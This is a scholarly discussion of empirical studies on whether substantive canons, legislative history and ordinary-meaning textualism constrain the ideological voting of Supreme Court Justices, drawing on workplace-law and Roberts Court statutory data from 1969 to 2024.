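In *Canons of Construction and the Elusive Quest for Neutral Reasoning*, Brudney and Ditslear (2005) examined more than 600 Supreme Court decisions from the Burger and Rehnquist Courts. They identified ten interpretive resources, including legislative history and both kinds of canon, and related the Court's reliance on each to the ideological direction of the outcome. They also ran regressions and read selected opinions closely.

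*Reconsidering Substantive Canons* (Krishnakumar 2017) compares its findings with those of an earlier study of the Supreme Court's workplace cases. In that study, the Burger Court relied on substantive canons in 8.3% of cases and the Rehnquist Court in 15.6%, while the use of legislative history fell from 46.6% to 27.7%. Liberal Justices tended to use both language and substantive canons to reach liberal outcomes, and conservative Justices used them to reach conservative ones.

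In closely divided cases, substantive canons were associated with conservative results. In ten of the 148 close cases, which Brudney and Ditslear highlighted, the majority relied on a substantive canon and not on legislative history, while the dissent cited legislative history. The majority reached the conservative result in nine of the ten. Brudney and Ditslear concluded that the Rehnquist Court was using canons to help produce "a judicially desired set of policies" and ignoring or sacrificing Congress's expressed preferences.

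The way the cases were selected partly explains why nine out of ten were conservative decisions. Liberal Justices cite legislative history far more often than conservative ones in this field, so a dissent that cites it is usually a liberal dissent from a conservative decision. A list of such cases would lean conservative even if canons had no effect on anyone's vote. The dissenters also give only one side's account of the legislative history, and the majority may have had good reason to think it weak.

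### Overtime pay at car dealerships

Critics have made the same charge about later decisions. One, writing for the American Constitution Society (2018), a liberal lawyers' organization, argued that in *Epic Systems* and *Encino Motorcars* the Court used canons that judges can choose at will to cut back protective labor laws in ways Congress never intended. *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2018) concerned the federal overtime exemption for any "salesman, partsman, or mechanic primarily engaged in selling or servicing automobiles" at a car dealership. A group of service advisors, who greet customers, suggest repairs and write up the orders but don't repair the cars, sued for overtime.

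The federal appeals court ruled for the advisors using two canons. The distributive canon matches each word in one list with the word that fits it in another, so that salesmen sell cars while partsmen and mechanics service them. On that reading, the exemption does not cover advisors, who sell repairs. The second canon, a substantive one, was the courts' long-standing practice of reading exemptions from this law narrowly, which benefits employees. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4, with the five conservatives in the majority. Thomas wrote that advisors are salesmen in the ordinary sense, and that "or" allows any of the three jobs to go with either activity, so a salesman engaged in servicing cars is exempt. He also rejected the narrow reading of exemptions because nothing in the law's text called for it.

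It is debatable whether this defeated Congress's purpose. Congress had first exempted all dealership employees, and in 1966 it cut the exemption back to the three named jobs, which suggests that it wanted other employees to have overtime. But Thomas pointed out that the legislative history did not mention service advisors. The majority also reached its conservative result partly by discarding a canon, which a tally of the canons that Justices use would miss.

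### Substantive canons across the Roberts Court's docket

Krishnakumar studied the Roberts Court's statutory decisions from January 2006 to the end of the 2011 term, 296 cases with 603 opinions. She counted a substantive canon if an opinion's author relied on it, even as a supporting point, but not if the author mentioned it only to reject it. She graded the reliance as passing, some or primary. In *Begay v. United States*, for example, Scalia used the text and a dictionary to work out what makes an offense a "violent felony", then applied the rule of lenity because drunk driving did not clearly qualify, and she graded this as some reliance. She took the ideological direction of outcomes from the Supreme Court Database.

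She found substantive canons in 87 opinions, or 14.4%, a lower share than for any other tool except the common law. Justices relied primarily on a canon in only 25 of the 87. Scalia and Thomas, whom scholars had accused of using substantive canons to escape the text, were among the least frequent users. When their opinions did not appeal to text or plain meaning, they overwhelmingly relied on the Court's precedents. Language canons were much more common, but her figures for them conflict. She reports them in 67.9% of majority opinions, which would be 201 opinions, but in 32.3% of all opinions, which would be only 195.

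The table shows how often each Justice used a substantive canon in his or her own opinions. The last two columns count the conservative and liberal results in cases where the Justice wrote or joined an opinion that used one.

| Justice | Own opinions using a substantive canon | Conservative results | Liberal results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 11.7% | 23 | 22 |
| Scalia | 11.0% | 25 | 23 |
| Alito | 13.8% | 26 | 14 |
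| Roberts | 22.0% | 19 | 24 |
| Kennedy | 15.2% | 23 | 27 |
| Breyer | 11.3% | 13 | 30 |
| Kagan | 14.3% | 5 | 9 |
| Souter | 14.3% | 9 | 18 |
| Ginsburg | 15.8% | 16 | 35 |
| Sotomayor | 17.6% | 6 | 17 |
| Stevens | 25.0% | 11 | 28 |

Among the five conservative justices, only Alito used substantive canons mostly to reach conservative results. The opinions that the five wrote themselves reached 22 liberal results and 19 conservative ones. All six liberal justices leaned heavily toward liberal results. Krishnakumar infers that canons may have "some, at least mild, constraining effect on the conservative justices", and suggests that scholars may owe them an apology.

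Krishnakumar's figures don't establish that substantive canons constrained the Justices even mildly. If we add up her table and include the few results that were neither liberal nor conservative, conservative Justices reached conservative results in 116 of 232 instances (50%) and liberal Justices in 60 of 204 (29%), a gap of about 21 points. To know whether canons narrowed that gap, we would need the gap in the same Justices' opinions without a substantive canon, which Krishnakumar doesn't report. The Court decided 138 of the 296 cases unanimously, so conservatives must have joined many liberal results whatever tools the opinions used. The Justices may also have cited canons more readily when they reached a result they disliked. Krishnakumar cautions that her data show how Justices publicly justify their decisions, not what motivated them.

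The balance also depends on which canons a Justice uses. Scalia wrote five opinions in which a substantive canon supported a liberal result, and four of them invoked lenity. The Database codes a win for the accused as liberal, so lenity almost always counts on the liberal side. Counting results can't show whether Scalia was following a rule against his politics in those four opinions or had a sympathy for criminal defendants that the label "conservative" doesn't capture.

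### Canons that helped Congress

Krishnakumar also disputes that substantive canons usually defeat Congress's intent. By her reading, only 15 of the 87 opinions used one in a way that arguably did so. One of her counterexamples is *Skilling v. United States*. Congress had passed a fraud statute to reverse an earlier Supreme Court decision, and Jeffrey Skilling, an executive at the energy company Enron, argued that the statute was too vague to be constitutional. The Court applied the avoidance canon, under which judges prefer a plausible reading that avoids a serious constitutional problem. It limited the statute to bribes and kickbacks, the offenses Congress had most clearly meant to punish, so the statute did not cover Skilling's conduct. Without the canon, the Court would probably have struck down the whole provision.

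In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), Roberts used the same canon to save the Affordable Care Act's requirement that most people buy health insurance. He conceded that the "most straightforward reading" was a command to buy it, which the Constitution did not allow. But he found it "fairly possible" to read the provision as a tax on people without insurance, as the government had asked, and upheld it on that basis. A conservative Chief Justice thus reached a liberal result through a canon.

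It is harder to say that the avoidance canon constrained Roberts. Scalia, Thomas, Kennedy and Alito had the same canon available and refused to read the provision as a tax. The canon allowed Roberts to depart from the most natural reading of the text without settling how far he could go, which left him more room than a canon that only breaks ties. In *Substantive Canons and Faithful Agency* (2010), Barrett, then a law professor and now a Justice, argues that early federal courts also gave up a statute's most natural reading for a less natural one that the text could still bear, in order to protect some value.

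### Why the two studies differ

The two studies report similar rates of substantive canon use, 15.6% for the Rehnquist Court in Brudney and Ditslear and 14.4% for all Roberts Court opinions in Krishnakumar. They disagree about the ideological direction of the results, and much of that disagreement may come from the subject matter. Brudney and Ditslear (2008), in *Liberal Justices' Reliance on Legislative History*, note that Congress's workplace laws overwhelmingly side with employees, while tax and securities laws are harder to classify. A canon that limits the reach of federal statutes will therefore usually help employers in workplace cases. In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), for example, the Court refused to apply the federal ban on age discrimination to state judges because Congress had not plainly said it covered them. A study of the whole docket also includes criminal cases, where the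 rule of lenity favors the accused. In a later comparison, Brudney and Ditslear found that the Court relies on different canons in tax cases than in workplace cases.

In the 1980s and 1990s the Rehnquist Court created several clear statement rules, which require Congress to be explicit in the text before a federal law overrides state authority. Krishnakumar suggests that by 2006 the conservative Justices had the canons they wanted and lower courts were applying them, so fewer such disputes reached the Supreme Court. Liberal majorities also controlled both houses of Congress for much of the early Rehnquist Court, so a conservative Court had more reason to read statutes narrowly then than it did later.

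Finally, the researchers drew their counts from different sets of cases. Krishnakumar looked for the pattern that Brudney and Ditslear had stressed, in which a conservative decision rests on a substantive canon and a dissent cites legislative history. She found only four examples, against their nine, and took this as evidence that Justices rarely use canons to override legislative history. But their nine came from 148 closely divided cases, a rate of 6%. She searched 158 divided cases, of which only 60 were closely divided. If all four of her examples were closely divided, her rate among such cases would be 7%, but some may not have been.

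Scholars also disagree about what counts as a canon. Krishnakumar identified 39 substantive canons in the period she studied, whereas William Eskridge had counted at least 79 in the cases of 1987 to 1994. She checked her list against one that Eskridge and Philip Frickey published and found eight canons that they recognized and she did not. *The Canon Wars*, a review of Eskridge's work, observes that he includes ideas from law professors and some that are "simply aspirational". Under a broader definition, researchers will count more canons in use and more that look invented for a particular case.

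### Llewellyn's opposing pairs

The best-known argument against canons comes from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who in 1950 arranged them in 28 pairs he called "thrust but parry", each matching an accepted canon with an accepted answer to it. One thrust is the canon that naming one thing excludes others, which helped the employer in the meat-plant suit. The parry is that a statute may mention some cases only as examples, so the worker could reply that "putting on" is an example of the time the law covers. A judge can cite respectable authority for either reading. Llewellyn thought canons were largely decoration for decisions that judges had reached in other ways.

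His list shows that nobody can deduce the outcome of a case from the canons alone, because a judge must also decide which one applies. But it doesn't show that both canons in a pair are equally good in every case. Under another of his thrusts, when several states have adopted the same statute, courts follow the interpretation of the state where it originated. Under the parry, they need not do so if the other states' interpretations conflict. A judge can look up whether they conflict, so this pair amounts to a rule with an exception. With the first pair, the judge has to rely on the rest of the statute and her own sense of the language. Scalia accepted that canons are not absolute and treated them as evidence of meaning that other evidence could outweigh.

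Llewellyn's list of opposing canons established that judges have room to choose between them, but only studies of outcomes can show whether politics guides the choice. A judge who chose by tossing a coin would be unconstrained by the canons and entirely apolitical. Eskridge and Frickey argued in 1992 that politics often does guide the choice, and that the Supreme Court invents and reshapes substantive canons to fit the results it wants. They relied partly on the Rehnquist Court's new federalism rules. On their view, a canon can be closely associated with a Justice's results without having caused any of them.

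A fixed order of priority would remove some of this choice. Brudney argues in *Canon Shortfalls and the Virtues of Political Branch Interpretive Assets* that canons are easier to manipulate than other interpretive tools because they have no such order. The Oregon Supreme Court adopted an order that put the text and language canons first, legislative history second if the text was inconclusive, and substantive canons last. The Roberts Court has no such order. In 62 of the 87 opinions Krishnakumar studied, the Justices used substantive canons alongside textual tools such as plain meaning and language canons.

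Even a fixed ranking of canons would not constrain judges much if they could change the canons themselves. Krishnakumar found only four instances of an arguably new or modified canon in six and a half terms, and considers the Court restrained in creating or changing canons. But Heavenrich (2025) traces the decline and disappearance of four substantive canons, beginning with the one that resolved ambiguities in tax statutes in favor of the taxpayer. Bruhl (2025) thinks some of the current Justices are trying to reconfigure the whole set. The canon that overtime exemptions should be read narrowly could have constrained the majority in *Encino Motorcars*, but the majority abandoned it.

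## Legislative history: evidence of purpose or support for a preferred result

Purposivists rely on legislative history because it is evidence written by someone other than the judge. Textualists answer that a judge can find support in it for almost any result. Researchers have tested that claim on Supreme Court opinions since 1953 and on thousands of lower federal court opinions. Liberal Justices cite legislative history more than conservative Justices do. But there is little sign that Justices who cite it reach the results they prefer more often, except among conservative Justices writing workplace law opinions after 1986.

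### The textualist charge

Federal appeals judge Leventhal compared citing legislative history to searching a busy party for people one already likes. *Judicial Citation to Legislative History* (Abramowicz and Tiller, 2005) sets his remark beside Scalia's complaint that judges can rely on the material or dismiss it "with equal plausibility".

Critics also distrust the people who produce the record. Congressional staff write nearly all of it and members rarely read it, so staff can slip in interpretations that legislators never agreed to. The committees that issue the reports may also hold more extreme views than the rest of Congress. One appeals judge thought courts encouraged legislators to "salt the legislative record" with interpretations they had failed to get into the text.

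Defenders of legislative history reply that committee leaders need their colleagues' trust, and that opponents on the committee will expose a misleading report. Judges also give substantial weight to committee reports and sponsors' explanations of a bill, but little to remarks made after enactment.

Critics of legislative history often cite *Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), in which the Court considered whether the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited a voluntary affirmative action plan. Brennan and Rehnquist each read the legislative history in a way that suited his politics. Brennan, writing for the majority, concluded from the committee reports and debates that Congress intended to leave such plans alone. Rehnquist, in dissent, spent more than 25 pages arguing that the sponsors could not have been clearer in prohibiting them.

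The charge combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that liberal Justices cite legislative history more often than conservatives. The second is that Justices who cite it reach their preferred results more often than they otherwise would. The first could reflect only a disagreement about method, so Leventhal's image fits only if the second is also true.

It is easy to confuse using legislative history as evidence of purpose with using it to support a preferred result. In a 2008 study of workplace law, Brudney and Ditslear looked at decisions since 1986 with a margin of one or two votes. The majority relied on legislative history in 9 of the 17 decisions for employees and 9 of the 33 for employers. This apparent advantage for employees would exist even if legislative history had no effect on results, because liberal Justices usually write the close decisions for employees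 and cite legislative history more often whichever side wins.

### Which opinions cite legislative history

The broadest test, published in 2010, covered every opinion in every Supreme Court case from 1953 to 2006 that interpreted a frequently litigated federal statute. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how several factors affected the citation of legislative history. These were the statute's age, length, complexity, obscurity and number of amendments, and the ideological leanings of the Justices, the outcomes and the legislators who had passed the law.

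Overall, the legal factors mattered significantly more than the ideological ones. Justices were more likely to cite legislative history for long or complex statutes and less likely to do so for statutes that Congress had often amended. They also cited it more often for very new and very old statutes than for those in between. Majority opinions were the most likely to cite legislative history, and dissents were more than twice as likely to do so as concurrences. When one Justice cited it, others tended to respond with legislative history of their own.

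These patterns mostly make sense if Justices use legislative history as evidence. A long statute has more provisions that need explaining, and an old committee report may no longer describe a law that Congress has since rewritten. The habit of citing legislative history in reply to a colleague who has cited it fits less well, because it suggests that some citations are meant to rebut the colleague rather than to find out what a law means.

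Liberal Justices generally cited legislative history more than conservative Justices did, and both groups were more likely to consult it when they sympathized with the aims of the Congress that had passed the law. This is some support for Leventhal, since it means that Justices consult the record more often when they expect it to favor their side. But Justices who cited legislative history were no more likely to reach their preferred outcome than those who did not. This result counts against the textualist charge, but it does not prove that the record constrains anyone because, as with Cross's equal gaps, the effects of selective citation and real constraint might have cancelled out.

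### Liberal Justices and employers' victories

If judges use legislative history to support results they already prefer, this should be easiest to show in workplace law. The statutes mostly favor employees, the labor committees have often been to the left of the average member of Congress, and several long-serving Justices sympathized with workers. Brudney and Ditslear therefore expected liberal Justices to use legislative history mainly to justify rulings for employees.

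One study covered all 578 Supreme Court decisions on federal workplace law from 1969 to 2006 and recorded whether the majority relied on legislative history. It excluded mentions that only dismissed the other side's use of it. The Court relied on legislative history in 43.6% of its decisions for employees and 41.7% of its decisions for employers. If committee staff were planting pro-employee statements in the legislative history, those statements do not seem to have misled the Court.

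Eight Justices classed as liberal wrote 322 of the majority opinions and used legislative history in half of them, while the eight main conservatives used it in 31% of theirs. The liberals used it in 54.2% of their opinions for employers and 48.7% of their opinions for employees. That difference is not statistically significant, but it runs against the charge that liberal Justices use legislative history to support the results they prefer.

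Brudney and Ditslear describe this as a moderating tendency, but it depends heavily on Byron White, whom they classed as liberal although he voted for the employee side in only 52% of their cases. He often held the deciding vote and wrote many close decisions for employers, and before 1986 he used legislative history in 16 of his 18 opinions for employers. The other seven liberal Justices used it in 41 of 80 opinions for employers (51%) and 84 of 167 for employees (50%). Their use of legislative history looks neutral, which is still not what the textualists predicted.

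Brudney and Ditslear's regression supports the same reading. They interpret the negative coefficient for liberals' reliance on legislative history (−0.43, standard error 0.53) as a sign of moderation, but it appears to compare liberals with the baseline group, older conservatives. Adding the general coefficient for legislative history, 0.54, gives the effect for liberals, a tiny lean toward employees of 0.11.

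Why would a liberal Justice find support for employers in the history of a pro-employee law? Brudney and Ditslear read nearly sixty such opinions, and about three-fifths fell into one or more of three groups:

- **Employer defenses.** In *Beasley v. Food Fair* (1974), Brennan used committee reports to explain why Congress had excluded supervisors from the protection of federal labor law. Congress wanted to spare employers the problem of divided loyalty, so states could not protect supervisors' union membership either.
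- **Compromises.** In *Mohasco v. Silver* (1980), Stevens traced how Congress had settled on a firm limit of 300 days for filing discrimination charges. The limit balanced victims' remedies against employers' interest in not having to defend stale claims.
- **Claims that went too far.** In a 1971 case about a glass company, Brennan found nothing in the committee reports to suggest that "employee" included retired workers. The company therefore did not have to bargain with the union over their benefits.

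The same thing could happen with the invented law on protective clothing. Suppose the committee's draft covered "putting on or taking off" the clothing, and its sponsors dropped "or taking off" to win over members from meat-packing districts. A purposivist who reads the drafts would then rule for the employer, against the law's general aim of paying workers for their time.

Judge Richard Posner has suggested that Justices may vote against their preferences in minor constitutional cases to look principled in major ones. If liberal Justices did this in statutory cases, their pro-employer opinions would serve to make their use of legislative history look principled. Brudney and Ditslear know of no evidence of such plans in the private papers of four Justices that scholars have examined, and they list several important pro-employer decisions. They also checked whether conservative Chief Justices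 had assigned the liberals an unusual set of cases. Liberals used legislative history slightly more often in pro-employer opinions than in pro-employee ones, whether or not the Chief Justice was in the majority and so assigned the opinion. However, only four of their pro-employer opinions came from cases where he was not in the majority.

None of this shows that the legislative record changed any Justice's vote. Brudney and Ditslear studied only how Justices justified their decisions, and Brennan might have ruled against the retired workers based on the word "employee" alone.

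### Conservative Justices after 1986

Comparing liberals with conservatives gives a fuller test. The table shows the ideology gap in Brudney and Ditslear's figures, based on the share of each group's majority opinions that favored employers.

| Period | Gap with legislative history (points) | Gap without it (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–2006 | 57 − 36 = 21 | 59 − 31 = 28 | −7 |
| 1969–1986 | 40 − 38 = 2 | 53 − 31 = 22 | −20 |
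| 1986–2006 | 81 − 32 = 49 | 62 − 31 = 31 | +18 |

Legislative history was associated with a narrower gap in the Burger Court and a wider one afterwards. Each of these two changes has a margin of error of more than 20 points, so neither is reliable alone. The 38-point swing between the periods is just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

The swing came almost entirely from the conservative justices. After 1986, liberal justices favored employers about as often when they used legislative history (32%) as when they didn't (31%). Conservatives used it in only 27 majority opinions after 1986, and about 22 of those favored employers, including all six of Kennedy's.

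Brudney and Ditslear suggest that conservative Justices had come to use legislative history mainly to answer dissenters. Of the 12 divided decisions in which a conservative used it to support an employer, 8 had a dissent that used it too. Earlier conservatives had often followed legislative history to results that favored employees. Their successors seem to have treated it as something to rebut, and a Justice who consults committee reports only to rebut a liberal will naturally cite them for conservative results.

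### Leaving legislative history out to keep Scalia's vote

Scalia's arrival may also have affected what liberal Justices wrote. He regularly refused to join the parts of opinions that discussed legislative history, and he often wrote separately to attack them. Brudney and Ditslear found 22 pro-employer majority opinions in which a liberal Justice left legislative history out and Scalia joined. In 14 of them, the winning side had argued from legislative history in its briefs, so the Justice could have cited it. White wrote five of the 14, all in 5–4 cases, where his reasoning would not have had a majority without Scalia.

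If the liberal Justices omitted some legislative history out of tact, their remaining citations would look more partisan than their actual views. Breyer, for example, wrote five majority opinions that used legislative history, and four favored employees. Of his nine without it, five favored employees. This difference could suggest that he used legislative history more when it helped employees, but in three of his pro-employer opinions the winning side had offered legislative history and he had not used it. If he had used it in two of them, employees would have won 57% of his opinions with legislative history and 71% of those without.

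The evidence for this effect is only suggestive. Judges ignore many arguments in the winning brief, and Brudney and Ditslear did not check how often liberals ignored legislative history arguments before 1986 or when Scalia was on the other side. Liberals used legislative history in 31% of the majority opinions that Scalia joined, compared with 58% of those where he agreed with the result but wrote separately. But Scalia may have caused some of that difference by refusing to join opinions because they used it, rather than liberals avoiding it to please him.

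Scalia was also more tolerant of legislative history when his allies used it. He joined 17 of 18 pro-employer majority opinions in which a conservative colleague used legislative history, but only 10 of 19 by liberals. He dissented in four of those 19, so disagreement about the result explains part of the difference. In the other five, he agreed with the result but declined to join the opinion, and in three of them he criticized its use of legislative history. He apparently objected less to legislative history when colleagues used it to answer a liberal dissent.

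According to *Leviathan and Interpretive Revolution*, the share of the Court's statutory opinions that cite legislative history has fallen by more than half since the 1980s. The 2010 study of the whole docket found no evidence that Scalia had persuaded other Justices to stop citing it, and attributes the decline to conservatives who rarely cited it replacing liberals who often did. Replacement cannot explain why White, while still on the Court, went from using it in 26 of 42 workplace opinions to 3 of 17, but Brennan and Blackmun did not cut back. Scalia may have influenced a few colleagues in workplace cases without causing much of the general decline.

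Even if he did, this affected the Justices' reasons rather than their votes, because White and Scalia had already voted for the same side when White began writing. The absence of legislative history from an opinion in these cases is weak evidence that its author didn't consult the record before voting.

### Tax cases

How easily a judge can find support for a preferred result in legislative history also depends on who wrote it. In their 2009 comparison of tax and workplace decisions from 1969 to 2008, Brudney and Ditslear found that the Justices used committee reports in workplace cases to identify the bargain Congress had struck. In tax cases, they often relied on the reports for the committees' expertise.

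The two parties regularly cooperate on the legislative history of tax laws, and so do Congress and the executive branch. Brudney and Ditslear consider such cooperation almost unimaginable in labor law. A judge looking for partisan support should find less of it in a jointly written tax report than in a labor debate where each side was speaking to its own supporters. The textualist objection to planted statements is therefore weaker in tax. But textualists' constitutional objection, that Congress did not enact the report, applies equally, and Scalia made no exception for tax.

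The Court's use of legislative history in tax cases depended a good deal on Justice Blackmun, who knew tax law well and paid close attention to its legislative history for 24 years. After he retired, the other Justices took less interest in tax cases and were far less willing to use legislative history in deciding them. Since the late 1980s the Court has reasoned more uniformly across the two fields. So a Justice's use of legislative history can depend on the subject, the Justice's expertise and the period, and a count that pools all statutes will average over these differences.

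### Whose speeches lower-court judges cite

Appeals judges do not choose their cases as the Justices do, and they write for colleagues and reviewing courts. *The Ideology of Legal Interpretation* (2009) concluded that federal appeals judges' choice of interpretive strategies was at least partly ideological, though "not in a straightforward way". Abramowicz and Tiller tested Leventhal's image more directly in the lower courts by examining which legislators the judges cited.

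Researchers downloaded federal decisions from 1950 to 2003 that cited the Congressional Record, which prints the debates of Congress, and used a program to identify the legislator behind each citation. This produced 13,074 citations in 6,524 opinions, including some from the Supreme Court. If judges favor legislators who share their politics, Republican appointees should cite Republican legislators more often than Democratic appointees do. In majority opinions, Republican legislators received 40% of Republican appointees' citations and 39% of Democratic appointees' citations. In concurrences and dissents the figures were 44% and 37%, a statistically significant difference. Judges apparently feel freer to cite like-minded legislators when they write separately.

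Other judges' politics mattered more. Abramowicz and Tiller's estimates imply that a Democratic appointee on a trial court would cite Republicans 33% of the time if all the judges on the appeals court above were Democratic appointees, and 46% if all were Republican appointees. On three-judge appeals panels, Republicans received 42% of citations when both of the opinion author's colleagues were Republican appointees and 37% otherwise. Abramowicz and Tiller infer that judges cite legislators from their colleagues' party because those legislators are more likely to persuade their colleagues. The published version, *Citation to Legislative History* (Abramowicz and Tiller 2009), calls the influence of other judges modest.

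Abramowicz and Tiller's own counts fit the persuasion theory less well than the average suggests. On that theory, a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees has the most reason to cite Republicans, but such judges did so only 39% of the time, against 37% when sitting with two Democratic appointees. Most of the increase in Republican citations came from panels of three Republican appointees, where the author cited Republicans 44% of the time and had no Democratic appointee to persuade. They found no significant difference between Democratic and Republican authors, so this may be chance, but it may also be that all-Republican panels reach results that Republican legislators had supported.

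They did not record which side won each case, so they cannot tell whether judges who cited a party's legislators also reached that party's preferred results. They also left out committee reports, the sources judges trust most, and a legislator's party is only a rough guide to what a speech supports. Still, the findings suggest that partisan selection is weak when judges cite debates with hundreds of speakers. It is clearer when judges cite the statements presidents issue on signing a bill. *Signing Statements and Presidentializing Legislative History* reports that courts rarely cite these statements, but that judges who cite them favor presidents of their own party.

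## Textualism and ideology in 660 labor and employment decisions, 1969 to 2024

Brudney and Ditslear's count of workplace decisions stopped in 2006, so it missed most of the years in which textualism dominated the Court. In *Does Textualism Constrain Supreme Court Justices?* (2026), Brudney and the political scientist Lawrence Baum used a count that runs to 2024. They found that textualism had "virtually no constraining effect" on the Justices' ideological leanings. They found some evidence that legislative history had a constraining effect, in opinions by conservative Justices on the Burger Court.

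### The decisions and the comparisons

The study covers more than 660 statutory decisions about labor and employment by the Burger, Rehnquist and Roberts Courts. These cases make up roughly a quarter of the Court's statutory docket and span textualism's rise from a minority view to the standard one. It is usually easy to tell which side won, and so whether a result counts as liberal or conservative.

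A few cases don't fit the usual practice of coding rulings for employees as liberal. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a unanimous Court ruled for a Christian postal worker who had refused to work on Sundays, but conservatives are at least as likely as liberals to sympathize with a claim like his. In *Weber*, a win for the worker who challenged the affirmative action plan would have been a conservative outcome. Coders have to make exceptions for such cases or accept some error. Most workplace disputes are over pay, benefits and union rights, and don't raise this problem.

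Brudney and Baum mainly compared majority opinions that relied on an interpretive tool with those that did not. They made this comparison separately for conservative and liberal justices and looked at how it changed across the three Courts. The textualist tools were ordinary meaning, dictionaries and language canons, and the others were legislative history and purpose. If ordinary meaning constrains justices, the ideology gap should be narrower in the opinions that rely on it. Brudney's earlier counts with Ditslear had left out mentions of legislative history that only dismissed it.

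Brudney had already studied many of the 660 decisions. Brudney and Ditslear counted 578 workplace decisions from 1969 to 2006. The 2026 study covers only statutory decisions, but *Dictionaries 2.0*, by Brudney and Baum, reports that constitutional disputes made up fewer than 10% of the labor and employment cases in an earlier dataset. Even if we subtract 10% from the 578, more than three-quarters of the 660 decisions must date from 1969 to 2006. The results on legislative history before 2006 are therefore largely a second look at the same cases and can't count as an independent replication.

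### From committee reports to dictionaries

Krishnakumar's Jotwell review of a February 2025 draft of the study gives the share of majority opinions that used each tool in the earliest and latest terms. Although she studies the Court's statutory cases closely, she found the size of the changes "stunning".

| Tool | 1969–1976 terms | 2014–2023 terms | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | 1.0% | 30.6% | +29.6 |
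| Language canons | 14.6% | 47.2% | +32.6 |
| Legislative history | 48.5% | 13.9% | −34.6 |
| Purpose | 84.5% | 45.8% | −38.7 |

In the published version, Brudney and Baum likewise describe increased reliance on textualist tools and sharply diminished reliance on legislative history and purpose.

The rounded percentages suggest how many majority opinions each column covers. The smallest total that fits all four early percentages is 103, of which one opinion cited a dictionary, 15 used language canons, 50 used legislative history and 87 used purpose. The smallest total that fits the late column is 72, with 22, 34, 10 and 33 respectively. With groups of this size, chance could not plausibly produce any of the four changes. But an analysis of how Justices used legislative history in the last ten terms would rest on about ten opinions, written by Justices of both camps.

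The totals also imply that the Court went from issuing about 13 of these decisions a term to about seven. At that rate, the Roberts Court's 19 terms in the study would include only about 140 decisions. If conservatives wrote 80 of them and relied on ordinary meaning in half, the difference between their results with and without it would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so we can't learn much about smaller effects from the Roberts Court decisions alone.

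Nearly half of recent majority opinions still used purpose, about as many as used language canons. Brudney and Baum were therefore testing what happens when a Justice adds ordinary meaning to an opinion that may also discuss purpose. Like Cross, they could not observe judges who follow only the text.

### Results with and without ordinary meaning

In the Rehnquist and Roberts Courts, conservative and liberal opinion authors both reached the results one would expect from their politics more often when they relied on ordinary meaning than when they did not. The next table shows the pattern as Krishnakumar reports it for Jotwell. She gives the direction of the differences but not the rates.

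| Author and era | With ordinary meaning, compared with opinions without it | With legislative history, compared with opinions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative, Burger Court | No sign of constraint | Fewer conservative results, by a substantial margin |
| Liberal, Burger Court | More conservative results | More conservative results, but a weaker effect than for conservatives |
| Conservative, Rehnquist and Roberts Courts | More conservative results | More conservative results |
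| Liberal, Rehnquist and Roberts Courts | Fewer conservative results | Almost no difference, with slightly more conservative results |

Since 1986, the ideology gap has been wider in opinions that use ordinary meaning. This is stronger evidence against the constraint hypothesis than Cross's finding of equal gaps, because the difference is the opposite of what textualists would predict, and it holds for both groups of authors. Brudney and Baum call their findings especially robust for conservative authors in the Rehnquist and Roberts eras.

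In the Burger Court, liberal justices who relied on ordinary meaning in their opinions ruled for employers more often, but conservative justices showed no matching shift toward employees. This narrowed the gap between the two groups, but relying on ordinary meaning may have done so by favoring employers rather than by restraining judges. Congress wrote most workplace laws to protect employees, and a judge who considers only the text will sometimes miss protection that a judge who also considers purpose would find. The effect for liberals may also depend on how Brudney and Baum classify White, who often voted with the conservatives in these cases and whom Brudney had earlier counted as a liberal.

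The pattern after 1986 could arise even if ordinary meaning made no Justice more ideological, because reliance on ordinary meaning and disagreement between the two camps both grew over these decades. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the gap between the camps was 30 points in an earlier period, when the Justices used ordinary meaning in 20 of 100 opinions, and 50 points in a later period, when they used it in 60 of 100. Within each period, the gap is the same with and without ordinary meaning. But pooling the periods gives a gap of 45 points in the opinions that use it and about 37 in the others, because most of the opinions that use it are from the more polarized period. Comparing opinions within a single Court reduces the problem, but the Rehnquist Court alone lasted 19 years, and its membership and habits changed a good deal in that time.

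### Why legislative history stopped restraining conservatives

The longer count shows the same reversal among conservatives as Brudney and Ditslear's figures. On the Burger Court, conservative authors who used legislative history ruled for employers less often than those who did not, but on later Courts they ruled for employers more often than those who did not.

Brudney and Baum think that textualist criticism of legislative history may have produced this reversal. According to Jotwell, they suggest that Justices who thought legislative history could support any result became more willing to use it strategically, making the criticism a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

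Brudney and Ditslear had earlier offered a simpler explanation, that later conservatives used legislative history mainly to answer liberal dissents. In the early 1970s nearly half of all majority opinions used legislative history, probably including many in which nobody disputed what it showed. By the late 2010s about one in seven did, and the judges who wrote those opinions probably had a particular reason to bring it up.

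Suppose a conservative Justice writes 20 majority opinions, 14 for employers and six for employees. Her liberal colleagues dissent from many of the 14 and cite committee reports in five of those cases. She responds in all five opinions but mentions committee reports nowhere else. All five of her opinions that use legislative history therefore favor employers, compared with nine of the other 15 (60%). Using legislative history seems to make her 40 percentage points more likely to rule for employers, although it didn't change any of her votes.

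This account also explains why liberals show little change, since they went on citing legislative history out of habit. It explains the Burger Court less well, because conservatives there who used legislative history reached more liberal results. Those Justices may have followed the reports against their own preferences, or they may have cited the reports mainly when ruling for employees, to explain to themselves and their allies why they had to. A count of opinions can't show which happened. In either case, the Justices had no textualist colleague to discourage them from citing the reports.

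### Opposing opinions that rely on the same source

Brudney and Baum also read opinions closely to find out why ordinary meaning doesn't constrain the Justices. They chose Burger Court decisions in which the majority and the main dissent both relied on legislative history, and Roberts Court decisions in which both relied on ordinary meaning. In both sets, the Justices sometimes read the same words, or the same passage of legislative history, differently, and sometimes disagreed about which words or which passage applied.

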